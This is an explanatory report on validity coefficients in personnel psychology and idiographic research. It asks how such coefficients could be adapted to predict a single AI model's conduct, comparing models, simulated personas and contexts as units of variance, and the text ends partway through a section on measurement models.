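# Validity coefficients for a single AI model: prompts and contexts in place of persons

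## What does a validity coefficient measure in people, and why does one AI model not have one?

A validity coefficient is the correlation between people's scores on a test and a later outcome that the tester wants to predict, which psychologists call the criterion. When an employer gives applicants a reasoning test, the criterion is job performance, usually measured by a supervisor's rating. For a university entrance exam, it is grades. Personnel psychologists have used validity coefficients to judge hiring tests since before the Second World War.

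Researchers now test AI models with a similar hope. A short test that predicted a model's conduct in real work would be useful, because observing that conduct directly takes far more effort and mistakes are sometimes dangerous. But a validity coefficient is calculated from the scores and outcomes of many people, and a single AI model supplies only one score and one outcome.

### Five applicants and one number

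Suppose an employer tests five applicants, hires all of them regardless of score, and has a supervisor rate their work out of ten a year later. Allred's *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* starts from the same arrangement, because the full effect of a test is visible only if low scorers are hired too. The figures in this example are invented.

| Applicant | Test score | Rating | Score minus average (5) | Rating minus average (6) | Product |
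|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 7 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column does most of the work. Someone who is above average on both measures, or below average on both, adds a positive product. B, who scored below average and then worked above it, adds a negative one. The products sum to 7. That sum depends on the units of the two scales, and Pearson's correlation, the usual kind, removes the units by dividing by the spread of each measure:

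r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a test score, y is a rating, and the bars mark averages. The squared deviations add up to 20 for the scores and 10 for the ratings, so r = 7/√200, or about .50. A value of 1 would mean that the five points lie on a rising straight line, and a value of 0 would mean that the ratings have no linear relationship with the scores.

For an employer, the validity coefficient, r, measures how far choosing by test score improves on choosing at random. *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) expresses this improvement as a fraction. The numerator is the average performance of the people selected by the test minus the average of all applicants. The denominator is the gain the employer would have made by selecting on later performance itself. If performance rises in a straight line with test score, and the two sets of scores have the same shape of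 distribution, this fraction equals r whatever cutoff the employer uses. A coefficient of .50 then means half of the possible gain. With only five people, the fraction varies with the number hired. Hiring the two top scorers, D and E, gives an average rating of 7, compared with 6 for random hiring and 7.5 for the two best workers, which is two thirds of the possible gain. Hiring the top three scorers gives one third.

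The practical value of a validity coefficient depends on how many applicants the employer can turn away. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, worked out tables of this effect at the Western Electric Company. Suppose half of the present staff do satisfactory work and the employer hires the top-scoring 30 percent of applicants. With a useless test, 50 percent of the new staff will be satisfactory, and with a perfect one, all of them will. A test with a coefficient of .50 gives 74 percent. If the employer hires only the top tenth, the figure rises to 84 percent. If the employer has to take 95 percent of applicants, it is 52 percent, barely better than with a useless test.

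Taylor and Russell were arguing against a more pessimistic view, common at the time, that a coefficient of .50 was only 13 percent as good as a perfect one. That view concerns how closely a test predicts each person's exact performance. Selection requires less precision, since the employer only has to hire more of the better applicants. Researchers still have a similar disagreement about squaring the coefficient. Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, object that squaring makes a test with r = .40 look four times as good as one with r = .20, when it is twice as useful in hiring.

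Two tests can have the same validity coefficient but differ in which scores predict performance well. Allred gives two invented sets of a thousand people, both with a coefficient of .65. In the first, high scorers all perform well, while low scorers' performance covers the full range. In the second, high scorers' performance is uncertain. An employer who must avoid even one bad hire could safely use the first test but not the second.

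### What hiring tests achieve

For two decades the standard list of coefficients was a 1998 summary by the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reexamined the same literature in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and concluded that their field had overestimated many coefficients, typically by .10 to .20. A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares the old and new estimates. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, fell from .51 to .42 and now rank first. Tests of general cognitive ability fell from .51 to .31, work samples from .54 to .33, and unstructured interviews from .38 to .19. In Taylor and Russell's example, a fall from .50 to .30 lowers the share of satisfactory hires from 74 to 64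 percent.

These are averages over many studies, whose results differ. For structured interviews, the middle 80 percent of the estimated range runs from .18 to .66, so Sackett and colleagues prefer to describe the value as .42 "plus or minus .24".

Most of the revision comes from how researchers handled restriction of range. A correlation shrinks when the people in the sample are alike. If the employer in the example above had hired only the three top scorers, C, D and E, only they would have ratings, and the correlation would be .14 instead of .50. Three people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the shrinkage also occurs in large samples, and almost every employer has ratings only for the people it hired.

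Statisticians can correct for this if they know how much the test scores varied among all applicants and among those hired. Sackett and colleagues give the example of an employer who uses the test itself to hire the top half of applicants. The standard deviation of the scores (their typical distance from the average) among those hired is then .60 of its value among all applicants, and the correction raises a small observed coefficient by about 67 percent.

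That case is rare in the literature. About 80 percent of the studies are concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people already in the job, whom the employer had chosen in some other way, such as by interview. Hiring by interview narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that interview ratings correlate with test scores. If that correlation is .50 or less and the employer hired more than one applicant in ten, the standard deviation of the employees' test scores is at least 90 percent of the applicants', and the right correction is under 10 percent. Earlier summaries took the large correction from the minority of studies with applicant data and applied it to all of them. Sackett and colleagues, who had used this method and taught it to their students, now recommend no correction when nobody knows how the employees were hired.

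Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, reject that advice. They argue that the test under study may well correlate as highly as .90 with whatever the employer actually hired on, that hiring 30 percent of applicants or fewer is not unusual, and that Sackett and colleagues chose a correction formula that understates the effect of range restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) reply in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correcting wherever the necessary information exists. That information is usually missing, and they think severe range restriction is too uncommon to make up most of the studies. The two sides disagree about how severe the restriction was in the original studies, which few of the original researchers recorded.

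The ranking of methods seems less certain than the general fall in coefficients. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, point out that the new list mixes corrected and uncorrected coefficients, so a gap between two methods may be partly due to that difference in correction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of the complaints are not about their rule for missing information.

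More recent evidence on cognitive tests comes from *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, which pools 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and finds an average of .16 before any correction and .22 after. A rough calculation suggests that the dispute could make little difference to this result. Correcting for noise in supervisors' ratings, at the reliability of .60 that Sackett and colleagues used in 2022, raises .16 to .21. Adding the full correction for top-half hiring, as if every sample had needed it, gives about .33, which is still well below .51. In *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) also find that earlier work overcorrected, which they attribute to using national norms instead of the spread among recent local applicants. The tests are still useful at .20,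 where Taylor and Russell's employer gets 59 percent satisfactory hires instead of 50.

A validity coefficient measures how strongly scores on a test are related to a criterion in a particular group of people, so it can't be calculated without a group. The same test can have a different coefficient among applicants than among staff.

### One model in the applicants' place

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which then stay the same for every user until the developer releases a new version. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece of a word. The software randomly picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. When a setting called the sampling temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely piece. At higher temperatures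 it picks unlikely pieces more often, so the same input can lead to different answers. A run is one sampled response to one fixed input.

The input often begins with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions from whoever deploys it, such as to act as a purchasing assistant. The context is everything in the input that can differ while the behaviour under study stays the same. It includes the system prompt, the wording of the request, the role, the earlier conversation and the available tools.

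A test of cooperation could use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get three points each, and if both defect, they get one each. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other player gets none. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The model's test score is the share of its moves that are cooperative. The criterion is how often the same model shares resources or keeps agreements when it works as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions with tools such as email or a company's ordering system. For example, it might have to divide computing time with another team's agent or keep to a delivery date it agreed with a supplier.

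If the model cooperates in 70 of 100 games and keeps 55 of 100 agreements, its results fill only one row of a table like the applicants'. The average score is then .70 and the average outcome .55, so both deviations are zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The model's coefficient is therefore undefined, not low. Adding a second model would not help much, because two points always lie on a straight line. Unless the models tie on one of the measures, r is exactly 1 or −1, however good or bad the test.

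More runs do not help either. A thousand games would make the .70 a more precise estimate but still leave one row. A researcher also cannot get a hundred rows by pairing the first game with the first agreement, the second with the second, and so on. D's test score belongs with D's rating because both come from D, but the seventeenth game would be paired with the seventeenth agreement only because of the order in which they were run. With fixed inputs and independent runs, the correlation across such pairs would be close to zero for any model, even one whose play in the game matched its conduct at work perfectly.

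Brogden's fraction and Taylor and Russell's tables also apply to a different decision, in which an employer has a pool of applicants and can reject some. A company deciding whether to let this one model deal with its suppliers has no such pool. To calculate a correlation, a researcher needs something else that varies, which could be other models, personas that the one model plays, or the contexts in which it works. If the contexts were all alike, restriction of range would again be a problem.

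A single applicant is in the same position. D has only one score and one rating, so D has no coefficient unless somebody tests D and observes D at work many times, under different circumstances.

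## What did psychology learn by studying one person at a time?

Testing D many times under different circumstances is what psychologists call idiographic assessment, which studies one individual over many occasions or situations instead of comparing individuals. The practice is old. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) describes how experimental psychologists before the First World War almost always reported results for particular people, identified by name or initials. In the decades that followed, population research using questionnaires and averages displaced this style.

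The German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband coined the word "idiographic" in 1894 for sciences that describe particular events, in contrast to "nomothetic" sciences, which look for general laws. Gordon Allport, an American psychologist, popularised the distinction in English in 1937 and used "idiographic" for "the study of the individual case". He hoped to go beyond listing a person's trait scores and find regularities in how that person's mind works. In *Beyond nomothetics and idiographics*, Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues (2025) complain that psychologists have since used the word for several different things. They propose asking separately whom a study is about and how far its conclusions reach. A correlation across D's working weeks is about one person, but it generalises from the observed weeks to D's other weeks.

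Raymond Cattell, a British-American psychologist, gave the approach a statistical method in the 1940s. He pictured psychological data as a box with three dimensions: persons, variables (such as mood or reaction time) and occasions. Borsboom and Haslbeck note in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (2024) that many discussions of the subject still start from this box. A typical survey takes a slice with many persons on one occasion. Cattell's P-technique takes a slice with one person on many occasions and applies factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that would explain why some measures rise and fall together. Factor analysis across people may show that talkative people also tend to be energetic, while the P-technique may show that one person talks more on energetic days.

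*Individuals are not small groups, I* (Kurz, 2019) traces the method to a 1947 paper by Cattell, Cattell and Rhymer, and a later version, the dynamic P-technique, to a 1985 paper by Peter Molenaar. The original technique ignores the order of the days, whereas the dynamic version also models how one day's scores carry over into the next.

### Typing speed and typing errors

In *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), Molenaar argued that findings about differences between people usually do not apply to changes within a person. Typing is the standard example. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but any one typist who speeds up makes more errors. The numbers below are invented.

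| Typist | Typing slowly | Usual speed | Typing fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30 words a minute, 6% errors | 40 words, 7% | 50 words, 8% |
| Intermediate | 50 words, 4% | 60 words, 5% | 70 words, 6% |
| Expert | 70 words, 2% | 80 words, 3% | 90 words, 4% |

Within each row, the correlation between speed and errors is exactly 1. Across the three typists at their usual speeds, it is exactly −1. Pooling all nine entries gives −.60, which describes neither relationship. A manager who applied the negative correlation to a single typist would tell the beginner to type faster, and the beginner would make more errors. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. Real studies often test each person once, on what may be a fast or a slow day, so their correlations mix the two relationships. Hamaker (2024) works out the proportions in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*.

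Molenaar explained the problem with a concept from physics, ergodicity. If a gas is ergodic, following one particle for a long time gives the same statistics as observing all the particles at one moment. An ergodic psychological process would be one in which a long study of any one person gives the same averages, variances and correlations as a single survey of everybody. The process has to meet two conditions:

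- **Homogeneity:** every person's scores have the same statistical properties, including the same average over time.
- **Stationarity:** those properties do not change over time.

The typists fail the test of homogeneity because their averages differ, even though speed has the same effect on all of them. Effects can also differ from person to person. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) gives an example, based on a 1993 study, in which some schoolchildren put in more effort when they felt in control of their work, while others relaxed. It also illustrates a failure of stationarity with students learning calculus, who are likely to be more frustrated at the start than later.

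Molenaar concluded that researchers can generalise from differences between people to variation within a person "only under very strict conditions", which real psychological processes hardly ever meet. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (2009), Molenaar and Campbell applied this argument to personality. Questionnaires given to many people usually yield five factors, the Big Five, which include extraversion. Molenaar and Campbell instead analysed each person's answers over time. According to Lundh, they found two, three or four factors depending on the person, and how the factors related to the questions also varied between people.

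The same reasoning applies to validity coefficients. Even if a reasoning test has a coefficient of .30 among applicants, the correlation across weeks between the score D would get and how well D works could be higher, zero or negative.

### How far do individuals depart from the group?

The typing example shows that the two correlations can have opposite signs, but not how often they differ in practice. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, studied this in six existing datasets. In the first, 78 adults, 43 of whom had an anxiety or depressive disorder, rated their feelings from 0 to 100 four times a day for 30 days. The second contained heart measurements from 69 people in a sleep laboratory. The other four were mood diaries: one from people with personality disorders, two from patients about to start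 treatment in clinical trials, and one from 535 Dutch volunteers.

To match the two kinds of correlation, Fisher and colleagues treated each data set as a grid, with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. Correlating two measures down a column gives their relationship within one person, and correlating them along a row gives their relationship across people on one occasion. The first data set gave 78 correlations within persons and, from 78 randomly chosen occasions, 78 correlations across people. The table shows five of the nine comparisons, with standard deviations in brackets.

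| Pair of measures | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | .75 (.07) | .47 (.23) |
| Depressed mood and worry | .71 (.08) | .40 (.22) |
| Fear and avoidance | .46 (.11) | .23 (.23) |
| Positive and negative mood, first trial | −.26 (.07) | −.33 (.28) |
| Positive and negative mood, second trial | −.50 (.09) | −.58 (.21) |

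The average ratings agreed for 14 of the 15 measures, but this is weak evidence of similarity because averaging a complete grid by rows or by columns gives the same overall figure. The correlations are more informative. Fisher and colleagues judged that the average correlations agreed in four of the nine comparisons, all between positive and negative mood, and disagreed in the other five.

Individuals varied widely around these averages. Their correlations between depressed mood and worry ranged from −.11 to .89. Some people showed no relationship between fear and avoidance, which matters because therapists treat phobias on the assumption that less avoidance will lead to less fear. Across the nine comparisons, the correlations within persons had standard deviations two to four times as large as those of the correlations across people.

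That ratio exaggerates the contrast, because every row contains the same people at a different moment, so we would expect the correlations across people to vary little. But the differences between individuals are too large to be chance. If everyone's true correlation between depressed mood and worry were .40, and each person gave 130 independent ratings, the individual correlations would have a standard deviation of about .07 by chance, compared with the observed .22. Ratings taken a few hours apart are not independent, but when Fisher and colleagues removed the carry-over from earlier ratings, the standard deviation was still .21.

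Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried rejected the word "only" in a 2019 letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. They see a continuum between ergodic and nonergodic processes, and argue that inferences from group to individual can hold once a researcher has controlled for the relevant differences. For example, among typists of equal skill, those who happen to be typing faster make more errors, so the correlation across people has the same sign as the correlation within each of them. Random assignment can serve a similar purpose without anyone having to measure those differences. Adolf and Fried argue that when a clinical trial assigns a drug at random, the result describes the drug's effect in the average person, provided that the effect is stable over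 time, though it need not hold for every patient.

Borsboom and Haslbeck accept that a researcher usually cannot infer an individual's statistics from a group's. But they defend group data because a theory about individuals also has consequences for groups, so group data can be evidence against the theory. Scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people. *Statistics is not measurement* takes the stricter view that variation between people is uninformative about variation within them. The smoking example seems enough to refute that as a general claim, though any particular group correlation may still mislead about one person.

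Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, studied more than 4,000 young people who had to press a button quickly but hold back when they saw a stop signal. Many associations between brain activity and performance had one sign in the comparison across people and the opposite sign in the analysis of each person's successive trials. Part of this reversal may come from a change of measure, because the comparison across people used the difference in brain activity between successful stops and ordinary responses, while the analysis within each person used activity from trial to trial.

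By contrast, *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (2021) compared two ways of estimating correlations among beliefs about genetically modified food and childhood vaccines, one that accounted for repeated answers from the same person and one that did not. The two methods ranked 190 pairs of beliefs in almost the same order, although the sizes of the correlations differed. Some of that agreement was inevitable because both methods used the same answers.

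Researchers increasingly try to measure the gap between group and individual results. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) describes an "ergodicity information index", which estimates how much information is lost when one structure represents everyone. Strict ergodicity almost never holds in psychology, as Adolf and Fried also accept. How much a group correlation misleads about a particular person, if at all, depends on the behaviour, and finding out requires repeated observations of that person.

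### If-then signatures

Diary studies follow people through time, while another line of research follows them through different situations, which is closer to testing an AI model in different contexts. It began in 1929, when Theodore Newcomb recorded how 51 boys at a summer camp behaved in 21 situations, such as how much they talked at table and how often they played alone. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) reports that the boys' behavior in different situations had an average correlation of only about .14. A boy who was more outgoing than the others in one situation was often not so in another.

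Walter Mischel reviewed four decades of similar results in a 1968 book, which many psychologists read as an attack on the idea of personality. The most common response was to average each person's behaviour over many situations. This works for some purposes, since averages do show stable differences between people. But averaging measures only what this report calls a person's level (how often they show a behaviour overall) and discards the pattern (how that frequency varies between situations). Mischel gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One bullies people he has power over and is friendly to people who have power over him, and the other does the reverse.

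Mischel and his colleague Yuichi Shoda called a stable pattern of this kind a behavioural signature, made up of if-then statements: if an adult warns this child, then the child becomes aggressive. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, present evidence from another summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. They recorded how each child reacted in five situations:

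- another child teased, provoked or threatened them
- an adult warned them
- an adult gave them time out
- another child approached them in a friendly way
- an adult praised them

Almost any child is more aggressive after teasing than after praise. To remove such common effects, the researchers scored each child's behaviour in a situation relative to the other children's behaviour in that situation. They then divided the observations into two separate sets and correlated each child's five situation scores in one set with those in the other. If a child's variation across situations were only noise around a fixed disposition, these correlations would average zero. They averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk. Each child's correlation rests on only five points, so these averages are stronger evidence than individual values,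 such as the .89 and .49 that two children had for verbal aggression.

A reanalysis of observations of 63 college students gave a similar result for conscientiousness. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than other students. But their patterns repeated over time, with an average correlation near .5, while the patterns of students who considered themselves inconsistent hardly repeated.

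These correlations measure whether a pattern repeats, which is different from validity. The camp researchers compared verbal aggression with itself. To predict a model's cooperation at work from a game, a researcher would have to show that the model cooperates more at work in the same contexts where it cooperates more in the game. The pattern must also repeat, because no test can predict a pattern that does not recur. The children's friendly or helpful talk, probably the closest of the four behaviours to cooperation, had the least stable pattern.

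The camp method also requires a group. Without other children for comparison, nobody could have separated a child's own signature from the usual effect of teasing. Similarly, if a single AI model breaks more agreements when a deadline is close, other models may do the same. That is a problem for describing what is distinctive about the model, but not for predicting its conduct. A company that uses the model wants to know when it will break agreements, whether or not other models would too.

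Mischel and Shoda also looked for a better way to define a situation. Earlier studies had used places and activities, such as the dining hall or woodworking, but a pattern across those is little help in predicting a child's behaviour anywhere else. The researchers wanted features that recur across settings, as teasing does, so they asked children and staff to describe children they knew, and collected the conditions people mentioned unprompted, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These suggested two important features: whether an encounter was positive or negative, and whether it involved an adult or another child. Mischel and Shoda warn that if researchers choose features that do not matter to the person, the pattern will be unstable and meaningless. For an AI model, "a negotiation with a supplier" is a setting like the dining hall. Whether the other side can retaliate is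 a feature that could recur in many settings, and a pattern across such features might predict behaviour in contexts that nobody has tested.

### Wiping the memory between tests

People remember earlier tests, which has always complicated research on individuals. Someone might answer a reasoning question correctly the second time only because they had seen it before, or treat colleagues differently after playing a game about cooperation. In their 1968 textbook *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick addressed this problem with a borrowed thought experiment. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown the same question repeatedly, washing his brain after each answer so that he always answers as if for the first time.

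Lord and Novick needed this fiction to define their basic terms. A person's true score is the average score over endless repetitions of this kind, and the error is the difference between the true score and the score on any single occasion:

observed score = true score + error

Nobody can carry out the repetitions with real people, so psychologists have to estimate the typical size of the error indirectly, for example from how well two versions of a test agree across many people.

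With an AI model, the repetitions are easy. A researcher starts a new session with the same input each time. Some systems keep notes or files that a later session can read, and the researcher has to clear these so that nothing carries over. The model's true score in that context is its probability of cooperating, and the share of cooperative moves over many runs estimates it. If a model cooperates in 70 of 100 single games, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. With 700 of 1,000, it is about 3 points.

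Molenaar's two conditions also apply differently to a model. If the settings stay the same, stationarity holds until a new release changes the weights, after which results from the old version may no longer apply. Homogeneity holds among copies of one model because they have the same weights, so testing a thousand copies once each gives the same distribution of answers as testing one copy a thousand times. This is ergodicity in nearly the physicist's sense, but it covers only repeated runs in one context. It does not extend to different models, which can differ as much as people do.

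Contexts also have no natural order, as days do. In a diary study, today's mood depends partly on yesterday's, and this carry-over can distort a correlation. When Fisher and colleagues removed it from the heart data, the average within-person correlation between heart rate and a measure of how breathing affects heart rate shrank from −.35 to −.18. If a researcher resets the model between runs, the order of the contexts makes no difference. This removes one of the main weaknesses of Cattell's original P-technique, which ignores order. Order still matters inside a context, where the model's earlier moves in a long game or conversation are part of its input.

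Contexts can also depend on one another because they resemble one another. A researcher may learn little more from twenty paraphrases of one request than from one of them, just as twenty ratings from the same afternoon are little evidence of how a person's month went.

A diary study also samples days from the person's actual life, so thirty consecutive days include working days and weekends in about the usual proportions. A researcher who writes a hundred contexts for a model has to decide how many will involve a business deal, a hostile partner or a deadline. Records of how people use the model could supply realistic proportions, if its developer keeps such records and shares them.

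## What could take the place of people: other models, simulated personas or contexts?

Researchers have computed correlations for AI models across different models, across characters that one model plays, and across the circumstances in which one model works. The unit of variance is whatever each data point represents, such as a model or a character, and it determines what the correlation measures. In the running example, a company wants to use the prisoner's dilemma to predict how often a model keeps agreements with suppliers.

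| Unit of variance | One row of data | What a high correlation could help the company decide |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One model's average cooperation in the game and its average share of agreements kept | Which model to use |
| Personas | One model playing one character, in the game and at work | Which character to give the model |
| Contexts | One model in one set of circumstances, in the game and at work | In which circumstances to let the model act alone |

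### Other models

Comparing models is the closest equivalent to hiring. A company choosing among twenty models could give them all the game and use only the highest scorer, so Taylor and Russell's reasoning about selection applies again. Comparing models gives a between-model correlation, in which each model's average over contexts is one data point.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose something similar for leaderboards, which are public rankings of AI systems by test score. Their units are agent configurations. A configuration is a model together with the software around it, which controls, for example, how the agent plans its steps and looks up documents. They define predictive validity as the correlation between the configurations' ranks on the test and their ranks on scenarios outside it, and they suggest three ways to obtain outside scenarios:

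- split a benchmark at random and compare the ranks on the two parts
- rank the configurations on five of a benchmark's six subject areas, such as industrial chillers, and compare with their ranks on the sixth, such as hydraulic pumps
- reword the scenarios, rename the machines or add irrelevant details, and compare the ranks before and after

Patel and colleagues would accept that their worry about leaderboards was unfounded if the correlation reached .85 in at least two of these comparisons, but they have not yet run the study. Their main evidence comes from a 2025 contest in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. Among 20 teams in the planning track, ranks on the public and hidden scenarios correlated at .69. Among 13 teams in the execution track, the correlation was −.13, but its 95 percent confidence interval, from about −.64 to .45, is too wide to show whether the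 true correlation is negative or positive.

Average scores in the planning track were also 11.3 points lower on the hidden scenarios than on the public ones. A correlation of ranks does not measure the size of such a drop. If every team's score fell by the same amount, the ranking would not change, so a company could pick the best agent from the leaderboard and still expect too much of it.

A correlation describes a whole group of configurations, so it cannot by itself put them in order. For that purpose, Patel and colleagues suggest a separate score for each configuration:

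PV = α × average score − β × instability of rank − γ × unevenness of scores

Instability is the standard deviation of the configuration's rank across kinds of outside scenario, and unevenness is the spread of its scores across individual scenarios. Nobody has yet estimated the weights α, β and γ. The outside scenarios are still test scenarios, and Patel and colleagues have no data on real outcomes, such as how often human operators overrule a deployed agent.

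Other studies are also short of models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) checks the model ranking from one agent leaderboard against outside benchmarks that share at least six models with it. With only six models, an observed correlation of .50 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.52 to .93. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, had 17 models, for which the interval around the same correlation would be .03 to .79. They compared each model's average score on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with its behaviour in tasks such as writing reference letters, and found no useful positive correlation. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative.

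These intervals assume that the models are independent, but they are not. Eleven of Jung and colleagues' 17 models came from Google or Alibaba, often as several sizes of the same product. Including every available model would not solve this. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) notes that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a very few originals. Configurations are not independent either, since a researcher can make dozens from one model.

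Models also differ in size and amount of training, which can produce a correlation between almost any two tests. Sühr and colleagues make this point about benchmarks of intelligence. In the running example, larger models might both cooperate more in the game and remember better what they had promised a supplier. The game would then help a company choose between a large model and a small one, but perhaps not between two large ones. It might also fail to predict when the chosen model will break an agreement, just as comparing fast and slow typists doesn't show what happens when one typist speeds up.

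### Simulated personas

A single model can play any number of characters, so data points are easy to produce. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used this method on 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

Each prompt told the model to answer in keeping with one of 50 short self-descriptions, made up of remarks such as "I like to remodel homes". The researchers combined these with five ways of introducing a question and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 profiles. For each profile, the model rated the statements in two questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits, one with 300 statements and one with 44, and in 11 tests of related characteristics. The researchers presented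 each statement separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

Because every test used the same profiles, each profile's extraversion score on the long questionnaire could be paired with its score on the short one. The 1,250 pairs gave a correlation for a single model. Averaged over the five traits, this correlation was .90 for both GPT-4o and the largest version of Google's Flan-PaLM, and close to zero for models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

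High correlations of this kind partly reflect something other than the trait being measured. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at .84 on average. This was only .28 higher than the average for different traits, which implies that those correlated at about .56, ignoring sign. One possible explanation is that some profiles led the model to describe itself more favourably in every respect.

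Two questionnaires are also very similar tasks, so Serapio-García and colleagues added a task closer to ordinary use. They wrote 45 personality instructions, covering the five traits at nine levels each, from extremely low to extremely high, and combined them with the 50 self-descriptions to make 2,250 profiles. Under each profile, four models answered the long questionnaire and wrote social media posts. A separate program then rated the personality expressed in the posts. The questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at .67 on average, while the comparable figure for people is .38.

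Each profile told the model how talkative or anxious to be, and the same instruction applied to both the questionnaire and the posts, so the correlation of .67 does not mean that the questionnaire works better on models than on people. The instructed level alone correlated with the ratings at an average of .68 to .82, depending on the model. These figures are not strictly comparable with .67, because they are rank correlations and include only the profiles that targeted the trait. But they suggest that whoever wrote the instructions had little more to learn from the questionnaire. In the running example, a model told to be ruthless would probably defect in the game and break agreements at work. A high correlation across such characters would show that the model follows instructions consistently, but the company's purchasing agent has only one set of instructions.

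Jung and colleagues also object that the results may depend on which characters the researchers happened to choose. Characters may also affect how a model describes itself more than how it behaves, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested whether personas can stand in for students of different ability when estimating the discrimination of English exam questions. Examiners want questions that discriminate, meaning that strong students answer them correctly more often than weak ones. They measure discrimination by the correlation across students between getting one question right and the total score. The researchers gave 793 Cambridge reading questions to 42 models under four prompts: no role, a weak student,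 an average student and a good student.

For each question, Chen and colleagues correlated the simulated students' success on that question with the number of other questions they answered correctly at the same level of English. They then used a rank correlation across questions to check whether those with high values also discriminated well among real students. The rank correlation was .231 with all 168 combinations of model and prompt as students, and averaged .211 with one randomly chosen prompt from each model. It averaged −.006 when the only students were the four prompts of a single model.

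The −.006 measures how well four versions of one model reproduce differences between human students, so it is not a validity coefficient for any model's conduct. The four versions did not reproduce those differences at all. Comparing this figure with .211 is somewhat unfair, because a correlation across four simulated students is much cruder than one across 42. But the prompts also barely changed the scores. Models scored on average only 0.56 percentage points higher when told to be good students than when told to be weak ones, and GPT-5.5 answered about 96 percent of questions correctly in every role. The prompts were only a sentence or two long, and more detailed instructions about the mistakes that weak students make might work better.

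Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, replaced written persona descriptions with training. They calculated five trait scores for each of 15,775 people from their questionnaire answers. They then trained a small addition to a language model, leaving the original weights unchanged, to produce a person's likely answers from those scores. To create synthetic respondents, they drew new trait scores with the same averages and correlations as the human data.

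The answers to 20 statements kept out of this training grouped into factors much as human answers do, with a similarity of about .85, where 1 is a perfect match. Persona prompts reached about half that similarity. Milano and Marocco acknowledge that some of this success was built in, because they supplied the correlations between traits and calculated people's trait scores from all the statements, including the 20. Their better evidence comes from four questionnaires on other subjects, such as grit and procrastination. The synthetic respondents reproduced the direction of each questionnaire's main known link with the Big Five, although those links were not in the training data.

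Synthetic respondents like these might help a psychologist try out a questionnaire before giving it to people. But their answers are not evidence of how the underlying model would treat a supplier, because the respondents are meant to answer as someone else would.

Sühr and colleagues object to using human tests on AI in the first place. A personality questionnaire rests on a measurement model, which in its simplest form is:

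answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

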